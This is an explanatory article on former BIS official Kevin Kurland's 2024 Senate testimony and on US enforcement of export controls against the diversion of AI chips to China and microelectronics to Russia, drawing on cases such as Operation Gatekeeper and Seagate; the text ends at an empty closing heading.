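# Kevin Kurland on enforcing export controls against AI chip diversion

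## Kurland's career and the enforcement powers he oversaw

Kevin J. Kurland is a former US official who spent 28 years at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. He held the senior career post in enforcement for about five of those years. His agents and analysts worked to stop diversion, which is moving a controlled item, such as an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chip, to a user or country that the US government has not authorised to receive it.

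His fullest public account of that work is his sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 10 April 2024. In the written version, *Statement of Kevin J. Kurland* (2024), he called himself "the senior career official in Export Enforcement", the arm of BIS that investigates violations. An assistant secretary, at that time Matthew Axelrod, ranked above him. Kurland ran the staff who enforced the chip controls day to day, but he did not decide which chips China could buy. He is therefore a good witness on how cases start and where they stall, and a weaker one on whether the controls are wise. He also made his claims of success while asking for money. In the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Improving Export Controls Enforcement* (2025), he returns several times to the need for more analysts, more agents and better computers.

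### Career

Kurland joined the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 1997 from the law firm Graham & James, where he had been an international trade analyst. According to his official BIS biography, *Kevin J. Kurland*, he directed the Treaty Compliance Division from 2002 to 2006 and the Office of Technology Evaluation from 2006 to 2011. For the last two of those years he was also acting chief of staff for Export Administration, the licensing side of the bureau.

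Kurland sat on the White House Task Force on Export Control Reform from 2009 to 2017. In *Spotlight on Commerce*, a post he wrote during that time, he listed the task force's aims as a single control list, a single licensing agency, a single computer system and a single agency to coordinate enforcement. The government created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center at the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate enforcement, but it did not create a single licensing agency, and the State Department still licenses weapons exports.

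Kurland moved to enforcement in 2011 as director of the Office of Enforcement Analysis, whose analysts find leads and assess foreign buyers, and he kept that job for a decade. From 2019 to 2021 he was deputy chief of staff for policy to the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). His posts overlapped. A BIS staff list from December 2020 lists him in both the policy job and an acting role at the top of Export Enforcement. Beacon Global Strategies (2026), the consultancy where he now works, dates his senior enforcement post from 2020 to 2025.

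In 2025 Kurland returned from enforcement to the bureau's policy side as acting principal deputy assistant secretary for strategic trade and technology security, the top career job in licensing and export control policy. Matthew Borman had held the job before him, according to Akin, the law firm that Borman later joined. Kurland had evidently moved by October 2025, when Export Compliance Daily listed John Sonderman in his old enforcement post. CSIS's *Kevin Kurland*, a profile by the Washington think tank, describes the enforcement and licensing jobs as the two most senior career positions in BIS.

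Kurland left the Commerce Department in December 2025, according to *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* (Freifeld and Shepardson, 2026), a Reuters report that lists him among senior Commerce officials who had left. On 13 January 2026, Beacon announced him as a senior adviser in its new export control practice. He is also a non-resident senior technical expert at CSIS. In Beacon's announcement, he said that business leaders need advisers who can help them "anticipate regulatory shifts and inform policy decisions before they happen". He now advises companies affected by the rules he used to enforce, which is relevant when reading his statements since January 2026 but not his 2024 testimony, which he gave as a serving official.

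### How a chip control becomes enforceable

Several laws restrict exports from the United States. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson and Kerr, 2021), a Congressional Research Service overview, describes controls on goods including weapons, dual-use items and nuclear materials. The main statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It sets out the powers that BIS applies in detail through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a long list of controlled items and separate lists of foreign parties. Where the regulations require a licence for an item and destination, the exporter must get it from BIS before shipping. Shipping without a required licence is a violation that Export Enforcement can investigate.

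The general licence requirement for AI chips dates from October 2022. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), added two entries to the bureau's control list: 3A090, for chips above set performance levels, and 4A090, for computers and assemblies that contain such chips. Anyone exporting these to China, re-exporting them there from a third country or transferring them inside China now needed a licence, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial. The rule took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October. BIS said it acted because China was using advanced computing to plan military operations, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens.

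A country-wide control of this kind gives investigators simpler questions to answer: what a chip is, where it went and whether anyone held a licence. Some older controls, such as those on Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes, generally applied only when a person knew about the forbidden use. BIS acknowledged in the rule that China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry made such uses hard to identify.

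Factories outside the United States make most advanced chips, which makes export controls on them difficult to enforce. BIS regulates these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to certain goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. In October 2022, BIS added two new versions of the rule, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened an existing one to cover more sales to 28 Chinese organisations. A chip made in Taiwan and resold through Malaysia can therefore fall under US law without passing through a US port, where agents could inspect it.

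The controls have changed since Kurland testified. In late 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, to China, although Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any there. The latest change, a rule in force since 19 November 2026, tightens the controls. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restores licence requirements for several groups of countries and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. It also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

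### One suspect shipment

Kurland gave the senators a list of the tools BIS could use. Most of them would apply at some point if, for example, a US distributor sold a rack of servers with controlled chips to a trading company in Singapore that planned to send the servers on to China.

To start a case, Kurland's analysts looked for leads in licence applications, intelligence and the results of earlier checks abroad. At the hearing, he also listed the reports of suspicious transactions that banks file with the Treasury. For example, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, in 2024 after its own monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity.

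If the servers are still in the United States, agents can inspect and detain them, and they can order the return of goods already in transit. Detention is quick, but it leaves the buyer free to try again, as happened after BIS agents stopped a load of Nvidia chips in Atlanta. The Wire China reported that the exporter, Hsu, then turned to a network of warehouses around New York, where BIS investigators allege that workers relabelled the chips under a fake company name.

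Once the servers have reached Singapore, the main tool is an end-use check, a visit by US officials to confirm where an exported item is and who is using it. BIS export control officers posted abroad carry out these visits, which require the host government's cooperation. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials carried out a joint check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive.

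The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section, which codifies the 2018 Act's powers, also lets BIS subpoena records and testimony from the distributor or anyone else involved. If the recipient refuses, a federal district court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt. A request alone may often be enough to change what a supplier does. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

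If officials could not establish during a check that the trading company was legitimate, BIS can put it on the Unverified List, which restricts the use of licence exceptions and adds record-keeping duties for anyone selling to it. BIS can also use the harsher Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending the company specified US-controlled items and in practice cuts off most of the trade. Kurland told the senators that BIS works with customs officers to look for shipments to a newly listed company the next day. But the people behind a listed company can register another, a weakness Senator James Lankford called "whack-a-mole".

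Both lists are for foreign parties. A temporary denial order can also suspend the export privileges of American parties. BIS issues these orders to prevent imminent violations. In May 2023 it issued one against five parties over the diversion of civilian aircraft parts to Russia. They included a Florida company, a Russian airline and a freight forwarder in the Maldives.

For past violations, BIS can impose a civil penalty on its own authority. The penalty can be a fine, a longer denial of export privileges or both. As of April 2024, its largest stand-alone fine was $300 million, against the disk-drive maker Seagate. Companies that report their own violations can expect a smaller penalty, and under the Act a good compliance programme ordinarily counts in a company's favour.

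BIS agents carry firearms, run undercover operations, execute warrants and make arrests, but only the Justice Department can prosecute, and it must prove that the defendant acted wilfully. Eun Young Choi, a Justice Department official who testified beside Kurland, said that criminal penalties come only after a guilty plea or trial and then sentencing, often long after investigators first understood the problem. BIS can start every step before prosecution by itself, although it needs a court to enforce a subpoena and a foreign government's permission to visit sites abroad. In the Megaspeed case, the Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 visit.

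Kurland claimed that no other federal agency, and no other country, had "so expansive a toolkit" for enforcing export controls. That is plausible as a description of the range of BIS's powers, but it does not make BIS the only investigator, or even the main one. James Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the third witness, called HSI the primary agency for violations involving military goods, controlled dual-use goods and embargoed countries, and the 2018 Act leaves Homeland Security's powers unchanged. Part of the Export Enforcement Coordination Center's job is to keep the two agencies, and some twenty others, from interfering with each other's cases.

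### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

BIS cannot prosecute, so a good investigation is worth much less if no prosecutor has time for it. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which Commerce and Justice set up in February 2023, partly addresses this problem. The two departments lead it together, with the FBI, HSI and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service, the Pentagon's investigative arm. It aims to stop states such as China, Russia and Iran from illegally acquiring technologies that could shift the military balance, including AI, quantum computing and hypersonics.

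The basic unit is a local cell of federal prosecutors and agents from the four investigative agencies. Analysts from several agencies work together in Washington to develop leads and pass them to the cells. Choi counted 15 cells, while Kurland's written statement for the same hearing gives 17 locations, and neither witness explained the difference. Putting everyone together allows one case to use both kinds of power at once. In May 2023, the Justice Department announced the first round of Strike Force prosecutions together with the aircraft-parts denial order, and two of the five parties that BIS cut off were defendants in the criminal case.

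According to Choi, the cells had charged 16 cases between May 2023 and the hearing, and four defendants had pleaded guilty. Seven cells had brought all 16 cases, so more than half of the network had yet to bring a charge. Kurland cited the same 16 cases as a sign of success. He gave the example of Linwei Ding, a Google employee indicted a month earlier and accused of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. By then, BIS was helping Japan and South Korea build similar structures.

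### Licensing and enforcement

Three times during the hearing, senators raised policy matters and Kurland answered that his job was enforcement. Senator Rick Scott complained that BIS had denied only seven per cent of applications to export to China in 2022 and approved 3,249. Kurland replied that he was "on the export enforcement side of the house" and that Export Administration handled licensing. Senator Richard Blumenthal wanted stronger measures against chipmakers whose products were being found in Russian weapons, and Kurland told him that tighter controls were a matter for "the other side of the bureau". When Senator Mitt Romney suggested making companies track their most sensitive exports and report where they went, Kurland said he could not respond to policy prescriptions but would enforce any rules that were adopted.

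Within BIS, Export Administration drafts the rules and processes licence applications, while Export Enforcement investigates people who break the rules or evade the licence requirement. BIS also does not decide on licences alone. When Scott pressed him, Kurland explained that Commerce, State, Energy and Defense all review each application, with intelligence added to the file. Kurland could fairly decline to defend an approval rate that he did not set.

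Enforcement and licensing still overlapped. Kurland's analysts supplied derogatory information that could get a licence application denied. They also nominated the overwhelming majority of companies added to the Entity List, although Export Administration chairs the committee that handles changes to the list. Kurland thought too much separation was dangerous. He told Romney that in many partner countries licensing and enforcement officials have little contact, so enforcement officials do not know what licence applications are coming in, and licensing officials do not know what is actually leaving the country. He called the second gap the biggest vulnerability, because it hides exports for which nobody applied for a licence.

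Kurland was also familiar with the questions he did not address. He had been acting chief of staff on the licensing side and had spent eight years on the White House reform task force. The year after the hearing, he was running licensing and export control policy.

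## AI chips reaching China

At the April 2024 hearing, Senator Romney told Kurland that some people see limiting the supply of chips as the only way to prevent the worst uses of AI, and asked whether the United States could do that.

Kurland did not answer yes or no but called it "a complex problem set", according to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. He said factories outside the United States make the vast majority of chips, so officials have to work hard to identify potential violators. They rely on intelligence from all sources, on companies that check their own customers, and on penalties high enough to deter others. He said US agencies had issued more than a dozen joint guidance documents in a year and a half to get companies to "harden their supply chains".

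Kurland gave no estimate of how many chips were getting through. Romney had just asked the whole panel whether the controls were a sieve or more of a "drip, drip, drip". Only Mancuso of Homeland Security Investigations replied, saying that legitimate trade far outweighs illicit trade, which is surely true but not specific to AI chips.

### The four companies

Kurland's most specific evidence on AI chips was that BIS was about to add four Chinese companies to the Entity List. He gave three different descriptions of their conduct. He told Senator Scott that they were "involved with providing AI chips to China's military modernization programs". He told Romney that they were "explicitly diverting AI chips to the Chinese military weapons program". When Senator Hassan asked how egregious the violations were, he said BIS was listing the companies for "seeking to acquire AI chips" for military modernisation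 and military intelligence users.

These are different accusations. Providing chips means delivering them, but a company seeking to acquire chips may have none. Diversion implies that someone moved the chips to an unauthorised user. Hassan asked for details and got the mildest version, with no quantities, chip models or routes. The Japan Times (2024) used the first and third versions in consecutive sentences.

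The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the formal notice, *Addition of Entities to and Revision of Entry on the Entity List* (2024), the next day. It named the four as Linkzol (Beijing) Technology, Xi'an Like Innovative Information Technology, Beijing Anwise Technology and Sitonholy (Tianjin). BIS listed all four for obtaining, and trying to obtain, American goods to help modernise China's armed forces. It also cited Linkzol and Xi'an Like for supporting military-intelligence users. BIS did not mention AI chips or diversion in its stated reasons.

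The notice states that the companies obtained American goods, which goes further than "seeking to acquire" but does not support "diverting". It also leaves open whether they broke any law. BIS can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is involved in, or poses a significant risk of, activity against US security interests. A committee of several departments decides by majority vote whether to add a company.

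Kurland may well have been right about the chips, since he was under oath and his own analysts nominated most of the companies on the list. TrendForce, a market research firm, cited press reports that Sitonholy sold hardware based on Intel and Nvidia technology and offered cloud services. But the published reasons for listing the four companies support only the narrower claim that they obtained American goods for military purposes. By default, BIS would deny any licence to supply them.

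### Huawei and the next Huawei

Senator Lankford doubted that putting companies on the Entity List achieved much. He pointed out that the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, listed since 2019, was "still getting bigger". Kurland replied that the list was "not necessarily aimed at preventing their growth" but at stopping Huawei from misusing US technology. He had "a level of confidence" that the listing and the foreign direct product rule had significantly limited Huawei's use of that technology, but he offered no measurement.

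Lankford conceded that a Chinese company would keep growing and asked which company would be the next Huawei. This worry prompted his "whack-a-mole" remark. Kurland answered that BIS reviewed intelligence daily and changed its controls on individual companies and on China as a whole. He claimed only that these actions "retard and delay" Chinese capabilities.

Kurland was right about the list's legal purpose, but his answer makes it hard to judge whether the list works, because by his standard Huawei's growth is not a failure, and outsiders can rarely see misuse. The country-wide controls are a better reply to Lankford. A company registered in Shenzhen yesterday needs a licence for an advanced AI chip even if BIS has never heard of it. To get around that, a smuggler has to hide the chip's destination, and the later criminal cases are mostly about how people did so.

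### What a violation costs

Romney also asked what penalties companies faced for having shipped chips to China. Kurland said criminal violators faced up to 20 years in prison or a $1 million fine. He said the maximum administrative penalty was $365,000 or twice the value of each violation. The law allows the larger of the two, so an exporter who sent $10 million of servers without a licence could be fined $20 million.

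In a voluntary self-disclosure, a company reports its own possible violation to BIS in the hope of a smaller penalty. Kurland said in his written statement that BIS had changed its policies over the previous year to encourage companies to disclose significant violations. He told Romney that he wanted to stop companies that invest in compliance from losing out to those that do not.

Kurland repeatedly cited the Seagate case as his example of a deterrent penalty, though it concerned ordinary hard disk drives, not AI chips. In August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the foreign direct product rule to cover more foreign-made goods for Huawei. Two of the three companies that could make such drives publicly stopped selling to Huawei, but Seagate continued and became its only supplier. According to the bureau's *Order Relating to Seagate Technology LLC*, the company wrongly thought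 that only the last stage of its manufacturing mattered. An equipment supplier warned Seagate about the rule in January 2021, but Seagate kept shipping until that September.

BIS counted 429 violations involving 7,420,496 drives worth $1,104,732,205. It could have demanded a fine of up to roughly twice that value, or about $2.2 billion. Seagate settled for $300 million, payable over five years, and accepted a suspended five-year denial order that would cut off its export privileges if it broke key terms. The fine was 27% of the value of the sales and about 14% of the maximum.

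The Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* includes two later cases to compare with that figure. In February 2026, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, the statutory maximum for shipments to a listed Chinese company. In June 2026, it fined the German company Bosch for selling sensors and automotive software to Huawei. Bosch had reported itself and cooperated.

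| Company | Value of illegal sales | Twice that value | Penalty | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | $1,105 million | $2,209 million | $300 million | 14% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | about $126 million | about $252 million | about $252 million | 100% |
| Bosch (2026) | $72 million | $145 million | $36 million | 25% |

Seagate's record fine looks lenient as a share of the maximum. Three years later, Bosch paid a larger share even though it had come forward.

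Simpson Thacher's *BIS imposes $300m fine largest penalty ever against Seagate for violating Huawei* (2023) notes that the fine was more than twice Seagate's estimated net profit on the sales. Whether a fine that size deters companies depends on their chance of getting caught. If the fine is twice the profit, breaking the rule is still profitable on average when that chance is below one in two, leaving aside legal costs, reputation and the threat of a denial order. Seagate was easy to catch because its finance chief had said publicly that he saw no particular restriction on selling to Huawei. A shell company that sells smuggled chips hides its customers and may have no money left to pay a fine, so prison is probably a more serious threat to the people behind it.

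### How many chips

The most detailed public estimate came 14 months after the hearing. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

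The estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes, not a count of chips. The simulation ran thousands of times, drawing each input at random from a range. In the first route, shell companies buy chips from resellers in third countries and send them on to sellers in China. Press reports and the authors' searches of Chinese online marketplaces suggested about 70 such sellers, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150, each moving between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. In the second route, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts. Each orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips a year and diverts 40% to 99% of them. The authors gave a 75% chance that only the first route was in major use, a 20% chance that both were, and a 5% chance that their whole framework was wrong.

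The estimate depends heavily on how many chips a typical seller moves. Grunewald and Fist put the average in press reports at about 200 chips per seller a year, the bottom of their range. Seventy sellers at that rate would move 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the median estimate. They set the rest of the range higher because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 chips or more, and because large smugglers may avoid attention. That is reasonable, but much of the estimate therefore depends on sales nobody has observed. They also acknowledge that their method probably understates how difficult smuggling is.

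On the same estimates, smuggled chips made up a median of about 10% of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Most of the rest came from Huawei's chips and from Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China that year. The controls limited China's supply, but enough chips were smuggled to matter to individual AI companies or military laboratories.

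### Operation Gatekeeper

The best-documented smuggling case is Operation Gatekeeper, which US authorities announced in December 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Wire China put the total at around 7,000 chips and reconstructed the scheme from court records.

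Hsu used a Houston shell company called Hao Global to buy the chips from Lenovo, which sells Nvidia hardware to businesses. His first purchase, in October 2024, was 60 circuit boards, each able to hold up to eight H100s, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Hong Kong by way of Singapore without being stopped.

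In January 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hsu $1.5 million. Two days later, he paid Lenovo that amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 2,400 chips, this time naming a Thai AI company as the user. BIS agents detained the order's first shipment in Atlanta in February.

The group then moved its goods through warehouses around New York. Investigators allege that Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer, used a group chat to direct workers there to cover Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN". The exporters then declared the chips as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators found five shipments handled this way.

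In May 2025, agents received a tip about pallets of chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent in an undercover agent and then quietly removed the goods. The smugglers assumed that thieves had taken them. A person linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom if a team could inspect the chips first. Prosecutors allege that Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing technology company, organised that team. The inspectors opened the boxes while agents watched on surveillance cameras, and an associate paid the ransom into a government-controlled account. When the smugglers came back with three lorries the next day, BIS detained the goods.

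Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and, as of early 2026, were awaiting a jury trial in Houston. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the maximum Kurland had described to Romney.

The case supports part of what Kurland told the senators, as BIS used its powers to detain goods, work undercover and bring a case to prosecutors. His emphasis on offshore production fits less well, because these chips passed through a distribution centre in North Carolina and were relabelled in and around New York, where US agents have full powers. The first delivery still got through because of a false statement to Lenovo. Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had reported the later shipments "out of the goodness of their heart", and BIS cannot count on that happening again. The scheme involved about a twentieth as many chips as CNAS's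 median estimate for 2024.

Company checks stop some deals. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that prosecutors accuse three people of trying to buy 750 servers for $170 million through fake buyers in Thailand. One supplier's compliance controls blocked the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

### The Supermicro case

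In a much larger case in March 2026, federal prosecutors accused Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham firm in Southeast Asia. He had pleaded not guilty as of May 2026, when Gerut reported on the case. Prosecutors did not name Supermicro or any of its other executives.

The alleged $2.5 billion is more than 15 times the sum in Operation Gatekeeper. Hsu's group paid about $23,000 per chip, and a Chinese buyer in another case that Grunewald and Fist describe paid $50,000. At those prices, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 50,000 to 110,000 chips. The allegation is unproven and the conversion is rough, but it suggests that a single well-placed supplier could account for a large part of the CNAS estimate. If true, the allegation would also be a problem for Kurland's approach, which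 depends on companies to notice suspicious customers, because a senior insider can help a customer look legitimate.

Nvidia has played down the smuggling of its chips. In early 2026, a spokesperson told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". In a statement Gerut reported in May, the company said that it does not service or support diverted systems and that its own checks had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. Even so, Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million from China, according to the Department of Justice.

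### Changing rules

When Kurland joined Beacon Global Strategies in January 2026, he said he had "seen firsthand how quickly regulations and priorities change". He was speaking about export controls in general, but the rules on chips have changed quickly over the past two years.

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. At the same time, BIS published guidance on common diversion tactics, including warning signs specific to data centres and cloud providers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

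In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming denial. Sellers must have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. They must also certify that the total computing performance they export to China and Macau is less than half of what they ship to American customers for domestic use (Mayer Brown, 2026). President Trump had announced the change on the day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper. Chinese companies may now be able to legally buy one of the chip models that Hsu smuggled.

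The Diffusion Rule had included a licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China, and its end also left exporters unsure after May 2025 whether that requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance stating that such sales do need a licence, but that companies could keep using chips they had already bought. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, read this as a sign that American companies had been selling chips illegally for a year. The guidance does suggest that such sales took place. Whether they were illegal is less clear, since Morrison Foerster describes real uncertainty over which parts of the old regime had survived. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that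 a seller wilfully broke a rule when BIS had left its status unclear.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. BIS added the five new countries, Brazil and four in Southeast Asia, because it considers their risk of diversion higher than normal. American-owned buyers there are exempt only if the exporter files reports. In July, however, the Commerce Department loosened its policy on the United Arab Emirates, allowing the government and certain companies to receive advanced chips there without a licence, although Kurland had told the senators in 2024 that BIS kept an officer in the country to help prevent diversion.

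The November rule also covers remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad without taking possession of any chips. When Kurland listed for Hassan the ways China and others acquire technology, he mentioned hacking, theft, shell companies and transshipment, but not renting. The new licence requirement applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply such companies with more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide, and the computing power of linked data centres is added together. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

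When a customer rents computing power, agents have no shipment to that customer to detain, and a visit to the data centre may find every chip where the exporter said it would be. Enforcement will depend on whether operators know who ultimately owns their customers, which can be hard to establish. For example, Fortune Global belonged on paper to Wang Lei, but The Wire China connected it to a Shenzhen company through an email address in its website's registration and a supplier's regulatory filings.

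## US microelectronics reaching Russia through third countries

The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper paid about $23,000 for each Nvidia chip. Russian arms makers need components that are much more ordinary, and their suppliers buy them in small lots. Between January and October 2023, Russia imported $8.8 billion of the goods it most wants for its weapons, in more than 800,000 transactions, according to *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The average transaction was about $11,000, less than half the price of one smuggled Nvidia chip.

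By February 2024, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, of which 2,007 (72%) were of US origin. Products from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments appear most often.

A supplier can hardly overlook an order for 2,400 AI chips, but an $11,000 order for common components looks like thousands of others. The manufacturer may never see the component order, because distributors handle much of the trade and sometimes sell to other dealers.

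### From the factory to a Russian weapon

The manufacturer sells the part to a distributor. A trading company, sometimes newly formed, then buys it and conceals who will use it. The trading company takes delivery in a transshipment country such as Turkey, Kazakhstan or the United Arab Emirates, or in Hong Kong. It sends the part on to Russia, where an importer passes it to a military supplier. US controls still apply after the part leaves the distributor, but by then the people breaking the law may be the only ones who know where it is going.

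All four manufacturers told the Senate staff that their direct customers were not the main source of diversion, which suggests that the main source is their customers' customers. In July 2023, for example, an informant emailed an investigator at Texas Instruments about a customer of the company's largest distributor. The informant named the parts and the companies due to receive them, and included photographs of boxes supposedly bound for Russia. Texas Instruments and the distributor blocked the customer, but Texas Instruments did not audit the distributor.

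Some buyers do not need a distributor, because Texas Instruments also sells through its website, where customers tick a box to confirm that the parts are not for military use. When BIS asked who had ultimately received parts that a suspected diverter bought there, the company could say only that the buyer had ticked the box.

At the April 2024 hearing, Kurland described one warning sign as companies that "did not exist prior to the invasion" of Ukraine in 2022 but were now receiving goods that called for closer checks. A seller can easily check when a buyer registered. But this test will also flag many honest new businesses, and a smuggler can avoid it by using an older company.

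### Kurland's exchange with Blumenthal

Kurland was answering Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the investigations subcommittee and told him that the system was not working. Blumenthal cited a surge in the four manufacturers' exports to Kazakhstan, Armenia, Georgia, Finland and Turkey between 2021 and 2022. Exports to Kazakhstan had risen by more than 1,000%. Blumenthal (2024) had sent the same figures to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, that February.

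Kurland confirmed that he knew about the trend. According to the transcript from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, he said the vast majority of the shipments came through countries outside a 39-country coalition that had agreed to impose similar controls on Russia, naming China and the UAE. Blumenthal pointed out that he himself had mentioned neither country, and that Finland and Turkey belong to NATO.

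The subcommittee's later report supports Kurland on where most of the parts came from. Its staff wrote that companies in China and Hong Kong were understood to account for the vast majority of the flow, although the four manufacturers' exports there fell each year from 2021 to 2023. In 2023, exports to Kazakhstan were still more than 550 times their 2021 level, compared with nearly 12 times for Armenia, 2.4 times for Turkey and 1.2 times for Finland. The increase for Kazakhstan was that large only because it had bought so few chips before. China imported $349 billion worth of semiconductors in 2023, and parts bound for Russia can go unnoticed in a trade of that size. The surge in exports to Kazakhstan is good evidence of diversion, but closing that route would not stop the larger flow through China and Hong Kong.

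Kurland said less about how the United States was pressing friendly governments. He mentioned a "whole-of-government effort" aimed mainly at countries outside the coalition. He gave a better example later, when Senator Hassan asked about Taiwanese machine tools in Russian arms factories. Taiwan belongs to the coalition, and Kurland, who had visited the month before, said it had recently extended its controls to 77 machine tools.

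Blumenthal then asked whether the manufacturers must know that something was wrong. Kurland said the supply chain was complex but that "industry needs to do more". He had signed more than 40 letters in recent months to major distributors, manufacturers and express carriers. He wanted companies to voluntarily stop selling to the buyers BIS identified, and to make arrangements with distributors so they could track the final user. Blumenthal replied that "talk is cheap" and asked for something stronger than "jawboning".

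### Did asking work?

BIS sends companies several kinds of warning letter. In a "supplier list" letter, it names foreign companies that aren't on its public lists but that it believes have supplied, or helped to supply, users or destinations of concern. In a "red flag" letter, it tells a company that a particular customer may have illegally re-exported the same type of item the company sold to that customer. BIS uses both letters to ask companies to check more closely before the next sale.

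There is some evidence that such requests change what companies do. In early 2024, BIS gave the four manufacturers customs data and asked them to compare it with their sales records. All four found buyers that posed a risk of diversion and took steps to end sales to them. AMD then ran its own search with commercial software and found 11 more.

The companies could have done this sooner. KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, had used similar data in a June 2023 report. Several banks contacted the institute to ask how they could use its findings, but no chipmaker did. By the time the manufacturers acted, Commerce officials were asking them directly and a Senate subcommittee was going through their files. Blumenthal was therefore right that encouragement alone had achieved little.

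### What the Senate staff found

In their September 2024 report, the subcommittee's staff called the manufacturers' efforts to prevent diversion "abjectly lacking". They judged the companies partly on how they answered trace requests and whether they audited their distributors' export controls. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that examines weapons recovered in war zones, sends trace requests when it finds a company's part in a Russian weapon. It asks when the company made the part and who bought it, so that governments can identify the middlemen.

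| Company | Answers to trace requests | Audits of distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Useful answers within three to four months | Yes, but not every distributor every year |
| Intel | 31 answered, after one to 14 months | No routine audits |
| Texas Instruments | More than 100 received, none answered by July 2024 | None since the invasion |
| Analog Devices | 20 received, no engagement by March 2024 | Yes, with yearly audits of all distributors planned from fiscal 2025 |

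The companies disputed parts of this account. Intel said it carried out several audits and self-assessments of its trade compliance each year. AMD said it had not audited its compliance department since the invasion because no specific problem had warranted an audit. Analog Devices said it contacted Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the US government trusted the group. Texas Instruments told the press that "any shipments of TI chips into Russia are illicit and unauthorized", according to Fortune (2024).

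The staff worked for a chairman who had already reached a conclusion, but much of their evidence came from the companies' own records. They chose the four companies because their parts are repeatedly found in Russian weapons, and did not assume that the companies' compliance was worse than the rest of the industry's.

The strongest evidence against the manufacturers comes from Analog Devices, whose experience suggests that a company can see much of its supply chain if it looks, even though the chain is complex, as Kurland said. After the invasion, Analog Devices reviewed its sales and stopped selling to brokers and resellers. It also set up a team to look for suspicious patterns in distributors' sales data, which blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 fiscal year.

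### Why intent is hard to prove

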